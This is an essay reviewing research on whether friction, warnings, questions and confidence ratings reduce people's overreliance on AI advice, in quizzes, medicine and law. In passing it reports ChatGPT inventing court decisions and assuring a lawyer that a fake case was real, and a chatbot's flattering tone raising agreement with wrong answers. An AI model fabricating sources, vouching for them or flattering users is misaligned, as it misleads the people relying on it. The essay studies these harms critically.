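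In the jar task, people whose advice left out the answer had to do the last step of a calculation themselves. This reduced overreliance by 28 percentage points and increased underreliance by 24. Many apparently kept their own estimate because they didn't want to do the sum. Relative to the time they spent on their first answer, this group also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw plain advice.

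Everyone in this experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, which Bo and colleagues point out is itself a forcing function. On the logic questions, control participants, who saw plain advice, still adopted 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their own answers.

Highlighted words are a rather obscure sign of doubt, because the probability of a word is not the probability that the conclusion is correct. Doubt in ordinary language may work better. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), people answered medical questions with a chatbot that prefaced some answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Participants agreed with those answers less often and made fewer mistakes. Even so, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that participants with access to the chatbot checked facts less, although they could search the web, and were less accurate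 overall than people without it.

### Questions in place of answers

A chatbot can also add friction through the way it gives advice, for instance by asking questions so that users reach the conclusion themselves. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, compared eight styles of advice. Their 98 participants judged whether 40 claims were true, could ask for advice on each one, and could then change their answer. Average accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it.

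One claim was that Phil Knight created ASICS, when he co-founded Nike. Participants would have learned about Nike from plain advice, but the questioning style gave them only the question "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" Across the five claims shown with this style, advice did not measurably improve accuracy, and participants took 18 seconds longer per claim than with plain evidence. Yet they became more confident, as they did with every other style.

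Advice that explained the evidence step by step raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points and took 12 seconds longer than plain evidence. The paper is inconsistent about whether plain evidence or the step-by-step style produced the largest gain. Participants said both the questions and the step-by-step explanations made them reflect, so feeling reflective was a poor guide to whether their accuracy had improved.

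Deliberately absurd advice also raised accuracy, by 18 points. One example described noble gases as having a "noble and mild nature" in society. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that people examine a claim more carefully when they notice the advice is unreliable. A simpler explanation is that the absurd advice still contained the relevant facts. The noble gas example also included what the participant needed to know, which was that the gases are odourless and react little.

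The researchers describe the study as exploratory. Each style always appeared with its own five claims, so some of the differences between styles could be due to the claims. The result for questions fits the Behavioural Insights Team's trial of a reflective chatbot, which was also disappointing. A question can direct attention to a gap in the evidence, but someone who doesn't know the connection between Nike and ASICS can't fill that gap by thinking.

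### Who checks a chatbot's answer?

Warnings and disclaimers often tell people to verify what the AI has written. Yazan and colleagues studied who does so. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant diversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time. Participants could also use a web search button or any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

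Most participants either always checked or never did. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites on all six questions, and 63 never visited any. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit these sites. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people had before the task, but they measured it afterwards, so seeing the chatbot's mistakes could have lowered it.

People were not detectably more or less likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.92), so they were not concentrating their checks on the answers that needed them. Visiting more websites was not linked to higher accuracy. Websites disagreed on these questions, and many participants wrote that they looked for agreement between sources, so one page that repeated the chatbot's mistake could have reassured them.

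People who consulted other AI tools more often tended to be more accurate. But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted those tools more than usual, which suggests that the people who consult other tools may simply be more accurate to begin with. People more familiar with chatbots and AI terms tended to give better answers when the chatbot was wrong, even though they did not tend to check more, so knowing how to judge a source may matter more than the number of sources someone opens.

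Half of the participants saw a friendly version of the chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people who saw the neutral version (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was not significant for right answers (p = 0.057), but its estimated size was almost the same, so a friendly tone seems to encourage agreement whether the answer is right or wrong. Designers could try to reduce overreliance by making the tone plainer, which requires nothing from users, but users would probably also follow good advice less often.

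Many people abandoned the survey when asked to install the extension, so the participants may not be typical. If the pattern holds more widely, people who always check don't need a reminder to verify. Those who never check ignored the search button already in front of them.

### What paying for accuracy changed

A user who can't verify an answer can still decline to give one, but people with access to AI rarely did so in the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. The researchers chose these details because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. (Newer models often answered most of the questions correctly, so the experiments show how people behave with a bad adviser, not how often chatbots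 are wrong.)

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. A later experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, which averaged 30 without AI and 76 with it.

Three of the experiments also tested payment. Participants in the paid groups earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost anything for declining. These are the results of the experiment with 843 people in which a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question:

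| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

When paid, people asked the AI for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when unpaid, but they still got far fewer answers right than paid people without AI. By the payment rule, declining every question would have cost nothing, but the average person with AI lost about 36 cents and the average person without it lost about 3 cents.

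The other two experiments with payment had similar results for accuracy. Across all three, payment recovered roughly a third of the accuracy that people lost when they had access to the AI. In one of them, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results. Unpaid participants then refused to answer only 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

A single notice that accuracy matters will probably do little to make people admit ignorance, since a single notice that errors cost money changed so little. When participants read the payment rule only once, at the start, payment did not detectably increase how often people with AI declined to answer (1% without payment, 2% with it). Payment did increase how often they declined in the two experiments that repeated the rule with every question, but those experiments had also dropped the confidence ratings, so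 the repetition may not be the whole reason.

The payments were small, and a surgeon or lawyer has far more than 10 cents at stake. Participants also couldn't tell from the payments which answers were wrong. A warning that a particular answer is doubtful could therefore help even though payment mostly didn't.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The more successful designs mostly gave users information about the particular answer. A warning during the conversation points the user to a message to doubt, which raises $p$, the user's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong. A clear explanation raises $q$, the chance of finding the error, or lowers $C$, the effort of looking for it. Writing a reply, answering a question or finishing a calculation takes effort but doesn't necessarily give the user a new way to find a mistake.

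The evidence doesn't fit this account perfectly. The disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment was the same for every answer, yet it had the best result on the logic questions. That may have been chance, since the same result didn't appear with the jars. Highlighted words did give information about the particular answer, but participants had no good way to use the model's uncertainty about a word to judge its conclusion.

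Forced thinking can still help when the user has the evidence but hasn't looked at it, as with the participant in Ghosh and colleagues' interviews who found a gap in the AI's plan. The advantage of informing people might also shrink over time. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly tested forcing functions and reflective prompts within single sessions. A step that only slows a professional down on the first day could still help her keep her skills over several years, but a half-hour experiment can't measure that effect.

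A warning about a particular answer also requires software that can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong. The program in *AI Watchdog* looked for flattery and other features of style, which are easier to recognise than a plausible factual error. In the group that could dismiss the warnings, it detected about 87% of the planned manipulations and gave a warning on about 23% of the messages planned as harmless. If a program for detecting factual errors had the same detection and false-alarm rates, and the AI got 10 answers out of 100 wrong, the program would flag about 9 of the 10 wrong answers and about 20 of the 90 right ones. About seven in ten warnings would then be false alarms.

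## Do reflection interventions help clinicians who use AI?

Asking clinicians to slow down or think again has a poor record, with and without AI. The more promising trials also gave clinicians information, such as how uncertain the AI's answer was. Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases. The main study in working clinics found that a tool that checks clinicians' decisions after they make them reduced errors.

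### Time-outs and checklists before AI

Doctors had techniques for questioning their own diagnoses long before they had chatbots. In a diagnostic time-out, a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis stops to ask what else could explain the symptoms. For example, a red, warm, painful leg looks like a skin infection, but if the patient has just had surgery and takes contraceptive pills, it could be a blood clot. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) found mixed evidence for time-outs and related techniques.

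Slowing down was the least effective intervention. In one experiment, researchers encouraged residents (doctors in specialist training) to slow down. The residents spent longer on each case but were no more accurate. Emergency doctors in another trial did no better when they had more time and no interruptions. In a third trial, extra care didn't help even on cases designed to trigger biases, where it ought to help most.

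Teaching doctors to catch their own errors has mostly failed too. In medicine, a cognitive forcing strategy is often a rule that doctors learn to apply themselves, such as looking for a second fracture after finding the first. Sherbino and colleagues taught such strategies to medical students in a controlled trial published in 2014. According to Hartigan and colleagues, the training did not reduce the students' errors on computer-based cases. In another trial, however, mental health professionals who had learned about common biases made fewer mistakes diagnosing bipolar disorder in children.

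*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* reports a randomised trial that also found no benefit. The tool seemed to improve participants' thinking when they talked through their reasoning in interviews, but the trial did not confirm this. The researchers couldn't rule out that participants had barely engaged with the tool when nobody was watching.

These failures are weaker evidence against interfaces than they may seem, because a doctor trained in a forcing strategy has to remember it and recognise when to use it, whereas software can show a prompt at the right moment every time. But software can't make the doctor engage with the prompt, and that may have been the problem in the tool's trial.

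Structured reflection has worked somewhat better. In an experiment by Mamede and colleagues, conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases and medical students less accurate. Hartigan and colleagues suggest that reflection may require enough background knowledge. That fits the experiments on headlines and AI advice, where prompts were more helpful to people who could already tell correct information from incorrect.

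The strongest results came from checklists. A surgical safety checklist reduced complications and deaths in hospital. But checklists work partly by making people rely less on memory, and a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis usually hasn't forgotten anything.

### What wrong advice does to trained doctors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan in 2025 to test whether training protects doctors from an AI's mistakes. The 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the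 six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

| Average over all six cases | Error-free advice | Errors planted in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. These averages include three cases without errors, so they understate the effect in the cases where the advice was wrong. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the group with flawed advice scored only about 62% on the cases with errors, on either measure. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

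Experience helps clinicians resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

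| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

It is less clear that automation bias explains these results. In a reply to the 2025 trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that its result may be the ordinary effect of wrong information, and that making doctors uniformly suspicious of AI is the wrong response. They seem right about what the trial measured, because its control group received good advice rather than none. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. A doctor who received a wrong blood test result would also make more mistakes, and nobody would call that automation bias. To test whether it matters that the advice came from AI, researchers would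 have to give some doctors the same wrong diagnosis from a colleague or a textbook.

Why doctors accept a wrong answer from AI matters for design. A reminder that machines make mistakes might help if doctors accept the answer because it came from a machine, but if they accept it because it is plausible, the reminder gives them no way to tell it from a right one.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested such a warning with pictures of dark and light cells, similar to those in Vicente and Matute's experiments. The simulated AI gave wrong advice on one kind of sample. In one experiment, people who worked alone misclassified 4% of those samples, those who had the AI's help but no warning misclassified 35%, and those who had both misclassified 32%. The warning seems to have done more to keep people from repeating the AI's mistake later. In the second phase, people who had worked with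 the AI had an error rate of 24% if they had not been warned and 15% if they had been.

### A traffic light beside ChatGPT's advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy that did distinguish between cases. They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT's recommendations either alone or with two additions. As before, the physicians worked on six written cases and could choose whether to consult the recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors, but this time the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1.

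One addition was a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The other was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Three language models from different companies each rated the recommendation, and the average of their ratings determined the light's colour.

The trial's registration, by Lahore University of Management Sciences, gives the planned rules:

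- Red meant that the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. One of these models had also supplied the advice, so the second opinion was not wholly independent.

Physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The flawed advice in the earlier trial had lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points, so the additions may have reversed about half of that drop. The comparison is loose because the earlier trial had different participants and a different model. The confidence interval is also wide, ranging from a trivial benefit to one that would have reversed almost the whole drop.

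The 7.6 points are an average over cases with right and wrong advice, and the benefit may not have been the same in both. If the additions had no effect on the cases with sound advice, they raised scores by about 15 points on the flawed ones. But a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the sound ones would produce nearly the same average. In that second scenario, the additions would do harm in ordinary use. With an AI that was wrong in one case out of ten, the average effect would be

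$$0.1 \times 20 - 0.9 \times 5 = -2.5$$

points. The trial is therefore good evidence that the additions helped when half of the advice was wrong, and much weaker evidence about a chatbot that is usually right.

The colour rules could well lead doctors to reject some sound advice. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy was 90%. A recommendation with 85% confidence from the three models would then get a red light, even though it would probably be right if that confidence was well calibrated. A doctor who read red as "wrong" would reject a lot of good advice.

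The registered plan describes a composite score that gives credit for the range of diagnoses considered, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. A doctor who sees a red light may earn a higher score by writing down more evidence against the AI's suggestion, even if she ends up with the same diagnosis. The accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis, which the plan lists as a secondary outcome, would be a better guide to what happens to patients.

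The researchers call the additions a behavioural nudge, but the gain may not have come from reflection. A red light may well make a doctor stop and think. It also gives her the new information that three models examined the case and rated the answer doubtful. She could score higher just by following ChatGPT on green and ignoring it on red, without thinking any more than before. To separate the effects of reflection and information, a trial would need a third group that saw an equally prominent request to think again, without a rating, and another that saw only the general accuracy figure, which isn't specific to the case. The general warning had little effect in the cell experiment, so the traffic light probably accounts for most of the gain.

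Planted errors may be easier for other models to catch than natural ones. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so the flawed versions contained claims that a good model might not have made. When GPT-5.1 makes its own mistake, it may rate that mistake highly, and other models trained on similar medical texts may make the same mistake. The lights would then turn orange or green in some of the cases where a doctor most needs a red warning. A trial with ChatGPT's natural errors would show whether this happens, but it would need many more cases because those errors are rarer.

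### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

In an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026), which *AI Watchdog* cites, three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice.

An earlier experiment found something that did seem to help and required no extra effort. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health crisis. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were supposed to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion, so the same story could be about a white man for one participant and a Black man for another.

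Some participants got advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased to suggest police help much more often for African-American and Muslim men. One group got a recommendation, along the lines of "our model thinks you should call for police help". For another group, the software only flagged the call for a risk of violence and left the participant to decide what to do.

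The table gives the odds ratios for clinicians. A value of 1 means race or religion made no difference, and 1.5 means the odds of calling the police were 50% higher.

| Comparison | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American men against white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Muslim men against men whose religion was not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |

Clinicians showed no detectable bias on their own or when the model only raised a flag, but they became biased when it recommended an action. The other participants showed the same pattern. The evidence for a difference between recommendations and flags is stronger for religion than for race. Among clinicians, a rough test on the published confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.03 for religion and 0.25 for race.

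Presenting good advice as a flag also weakened its effect. A recommendation from an unbiased version of the model multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, compared with 1.57 for a flag. With the biased model, a recommendation multiplied the odds by 2.82 and a flag by 0.87. So flags from the unbiased model still influenced clinicians somewhat, while those from the biased model were, on average, ignored. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model's output favored calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable.

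A change of wording may succeed where forced thinking failed partly because this kind of bias is almost impossible to see in a single case. A clinician who reads about an agitated Black man and a recommendation to call the police can't see that the model would have suggested medical help for a white man with the same story. However long she thinks about the call, she can find nothing wrong with the advice. Fok and Weld's example of two identical loan applications shows the same difficulty. A flag reduces the model's influence on the decision, which helps whether or not anyone notices the bias.

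The comparison between the experiments is indirect because they had different participants and designs, so it doesn't show that wording always works better than forced thinking.

### Explanations for radiologists

Doctors could also check an AI's diagnosis more easily if they saw the reasoning behind it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each read 20 real cases, with scans, and typed in a diagnosis. Some had no AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

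| Advice | Gain over radiologists without AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | How often the AI's first answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% |
| List of five diagnoses | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% |

The list is the closest to a diagnostic time-out, because it shows the doctor alternatives before she commits to a diagnosis, but it had the smallest estimated benefit. One case may show why. A 59-year-old woman who had been blind in her right eye for several years came in with pain in that eye, and scans showed a mass there and tumours in her liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The AI's list of five possible diagnoses left out melanoma. The step-by-step version took her long-standing blindness as a sign of an old eye disease, such as melanoma, that had since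 spread. A list of alternatives can help only if it includes the correct diagnosis, and in four of the 20 cases it didn't.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. But part of the result may be due to GPT-4 giving slightly better answers when asked to reason step by step, with 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15 (last column of the table). That one extra case could add up to 5 points of accuracy for a radiologist who simply follows the advice, and the whole advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a bare diagnosis was 7.2 points. That advantage was only just significant (p = 0.04), and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics (p = 0.081).

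In the experiment, radiologists did better with this kind of advice than with none. To find out whether the reasoning itself helped, the researchers would have to show them the same diagnoses with and without it.

### What it costs to reject good advice

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) opens with a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved at first, then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. An AI model that had scanned the records correctly flagged the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, as a possible cause. The story illustrates a study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, published in *Science* in April 2026, in which the model diagnosed patients better than doctors did. A team that had learned to distrust such suggestions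 might have kept adjusting the medication.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, suggests how large this loss can be. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. That puts the physicians at roughly 20%.

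Those two figures can illustrate what a doctor gains or loses by rejecting such advice. Suppose she sees 100 similar cases and normally follows the system, which is right on 85 of them. Suppose also that when she rejects its answer and uses her own, she is right 20% of the time, whether or not the system was right. On average, she then gains 0.2 correct diagnoses for each wrong answer she rejects and loses 0.8 for each right one.

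If a reflection intervention made her reject all 15 of the system's wrong answers, she would gain 15 × 0.2, or 3, correct diagnoses. She would lose all of that gain if the intervention also made her reject 4 of the 85 right answers. If she were right half the time on her own, and everything else stayed the same, she could reject 15 of the right answers without ending up worse off.

Both limits are probably too generous. The cases that defeat the system are likely to be harder than average for doctors too, so a doctor who rightly distrusts its answer may still not find the correct one. No intervention in the experiments so far has come close to catching every error, either. (As in the example with 100 pieces of advice, this counts all mistakes as equally bad.)

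The better the AI is compared with the doctor, the more precisely an intervention has to target the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI is wrong in 15 of 100 cases. A general request to be careful applies to all 100, including the 85 the AI got right. A warning shown in only 20 cases, including most of the 15 wrong ones, would lead doctors to reconsider far fewer correct answers.

### An AI that checks the doctor

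Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, uses an AI to check clinicians, whereas all the designs so far ask clinicians to check an AI. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the electronic record while the clinician works and comments on what she has already written or ordered. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without the tool, across 15 clinics. Several of the researchers work for Penda, and others work for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, the model behind the tool.

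Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. They treat patients of every age with every kind of complaint. When a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the tool checks it in the background. If it finds no problem, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell that the clinician can open or ignore. A serious one produces a red pop-up that she has to read and acknowledge before continuing, though she doesn't have to follow the advice. In one example, a red alert helped a clinician notice and remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

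Independent physicians then reviewed the records, without the patients' names, and looked for errors.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to prevent one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that without the tool, about a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and more than half involved a treatment error. Clinicians who make that many mistakes can benefit a lot from a second opinion, and specialists in a well-equipped hospital would probably benefit less.

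It isn't certain that patients were better off. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so a benefit would be hard to detect this way. The reviewers judged care by the clinicians' notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. This could partly explain why errors in history-taking fell the most.

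AI Consult has some advantages over designs that make people think before they see an AI's answer. The clinician always forms her own view first, as in an answer-first design, but this adds no extra step because writing down a diagnosis is already part of her job. The interruption also comes with a specific reason. AI Consult has all the features that Hartigan and colleagues list for the most effective decision support systems in medicine: it runs on a computer, starts automatically as part of the normal work, gives advice at the time and place of the decision, and recommends something the doctor can act on.

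In the first version of Penda's tool, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda's reviewers audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but in many cases clinicians had ignored correct and useful feedback. The visible problem was that clinicians relied on the AI too little, and the red pop-up was partly a remedy for this. Interruptions can therefore push people towards an AI's advice as well as away from it.

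Timing also mattered. Penda first considered checking each case when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. This is a practical reason to interrupt clinicians before they tell the patient their decision, even if they have already made it.

The study can't show how much the interruption itself contributed, because no group received the same comments without the pop-ups. The first version offered optional comments, but it was a different tool used at a different time. The researchers also didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, so the study doesn't measure how often clinicians would have followed a wrong alert. Penda's patient safety reports contained no case in which the advice had actively caused harm, but such reports depend on somebody noticing the harm and linking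 it to the tool.

Penda also had to set the threshold for a red alert carefully, because clinicians began to ignore alerts when there were too many. Even so, the tool's checks initially came back red in 45% of visits at the start of the study and 35% by the end. Korom and colleagues take the fall as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that trigger an alert. Clinicians may partly have learned to enter what the software checked for, since leaving out a patient's vital signs was enough to trigger a red alert. Recording vital signs is good practice either way. The study didn't test whether clinicians would keep up these habits without the tool, and the doctors who had to justify their antibiotic prescriptions lost most of their improvement within a year of the prompt's removal.

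## Can reflection interventions prevent errors in legal work?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of a reflection intervention with practising lawyers. Courts have introduced their own interventions, mainly by making lawyers certify that they have checked an AI's work and by fining those who haven't. Lawyers have kept filing false citations despite these measures, but we don't know how many they would have filed without them.

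### Cases that do not exist

The characteristic AI error in law is a citation to a court decision that the AI made up. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court in 2023. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, records that the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription covered few federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because of this response.

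One of the lawyers had tried to verify one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. A reminder to verify would have helped him little unless it came with instructions on where to look.

Undisclosed AI use and other AI problems have continued in the courts of England and Wales. A search of published judgments found at least 25 such cases in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. In a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

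### What the count can show

Damien Charlotin's count of cases involving hallucinations in legal filings stood at 2,334 in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

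Charlotin's database includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI had made up, apart from a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The count is therefore a reasonable minimum for how often courts catch the problem, but it can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. It also omits false citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer caught before filing. The second omission matters most here, because the database wouldn't record the errors that a successful reflection intervention helped lawyers catch.

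The cause of a false citation can be uncertain. In December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief whose author denied using AI to write the section containing them. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a different tracker listed the case as an AI incident even though the court did not establish where the citations came from.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. Some of this fall may be due to delays in recording, because Charlotin adds many cases late. Working back from the current total gives roughly 1,630 decisions up to 17 May, but the database listed only 1,455 that day. A backlog of that size could easily account for the drop of 59 between the second and third quarters.

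Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the decline. If he is right, fewer false citations are reaching lawyers, and the decline doesn't show whether lawyers are checking more carefully. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) are less optimistic about the models. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, they gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT. The share of false citations fell from about 25% with early models to 1.2% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. Both accounts could be right, because the study tested only models from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may make fewer errors.

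Small error rates add up over a whole brief. If each citation had an independent 6.6% chance of being false, a brief with ten citations would contain at least one false citation with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.066)^{10} \approx 0.49$$

If 1.2% of citations were wrong and the errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would still have about an 11% chance of containing at least one error. Checking is clearly worthwhile for the brief as a whole, even though a lawyer who has found nothing wrong with her last five citations may feel that it's a waste of time.

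### Certificates and fines

A lawyer who signs a civil filing in an American federal court already certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. Judge Castel applied this rule in *Mata* when he wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". The lawyers in that case had signed such a certification, so false citations have continued even where certification was required.

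Some judges wanted something more specific. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft filings or that a human would check whatever it drafted. Lawyers had to file this certificate when they first appeared in a case, perhaps months before writing the brief that needed checking. Later that year the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, proposed a certificate for each filing, so lawyers would have certified much closer to the time they decided whether to rely on AI. The court dropped the proposal in 2024, noting that its rules already required lawyers to check their filings. It has since cited Charlotin's database in a decision.

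The American Bar Association also told lawyers, in a 2024 opinion on generative AI, to verify the technology's output, with more or less checking depending on the tool and the task. Proposed state rules would be more binding. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch for its citations and quotations, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a court rule that requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

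A rule about AI doesn't guarantee checking either. In 2024 a federal judge in eastern Texas fined a lawyer $2,000 for fabricated citations, although the district's local rules already required lawyers to verify what AI produced. Lawyers might also come to sign the certificate as a routine, without checking. But the Texas case doesn't show that such rules have no effect. Charlotin's count can't show whether they work, because courts that adopt a rule may also look harder for false citations, so the number they catch could rise while the number filed falls. A better test would take random samples of filings from similar courts with and without the rule, before and after it was introduced, and check every citation.

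Sanctions vary. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that one judge imposed a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course on AI. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes another judge who barred a lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Liu and colleagues quote a court's view that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". It is hard for judges to know this, because the lawyers who were deterred don't come before them for sanctions. Still, lawyers who are caught don't always check their work carefully afterwards. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

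*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that, among 380 Indian law students surveyed, those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. The experience may have made them more careful, but it may also be that students who check more find more fabrications.

### Existence and support

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The cases were real, so looking up their names would not have revealed the errors.

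Checking that a case exists is easy. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit whose free software can compare every citation in a brief with a collection of more than 18 million. But she notes that the software does not check whether a case supports the argument, and that doing so "still takes a careful read".

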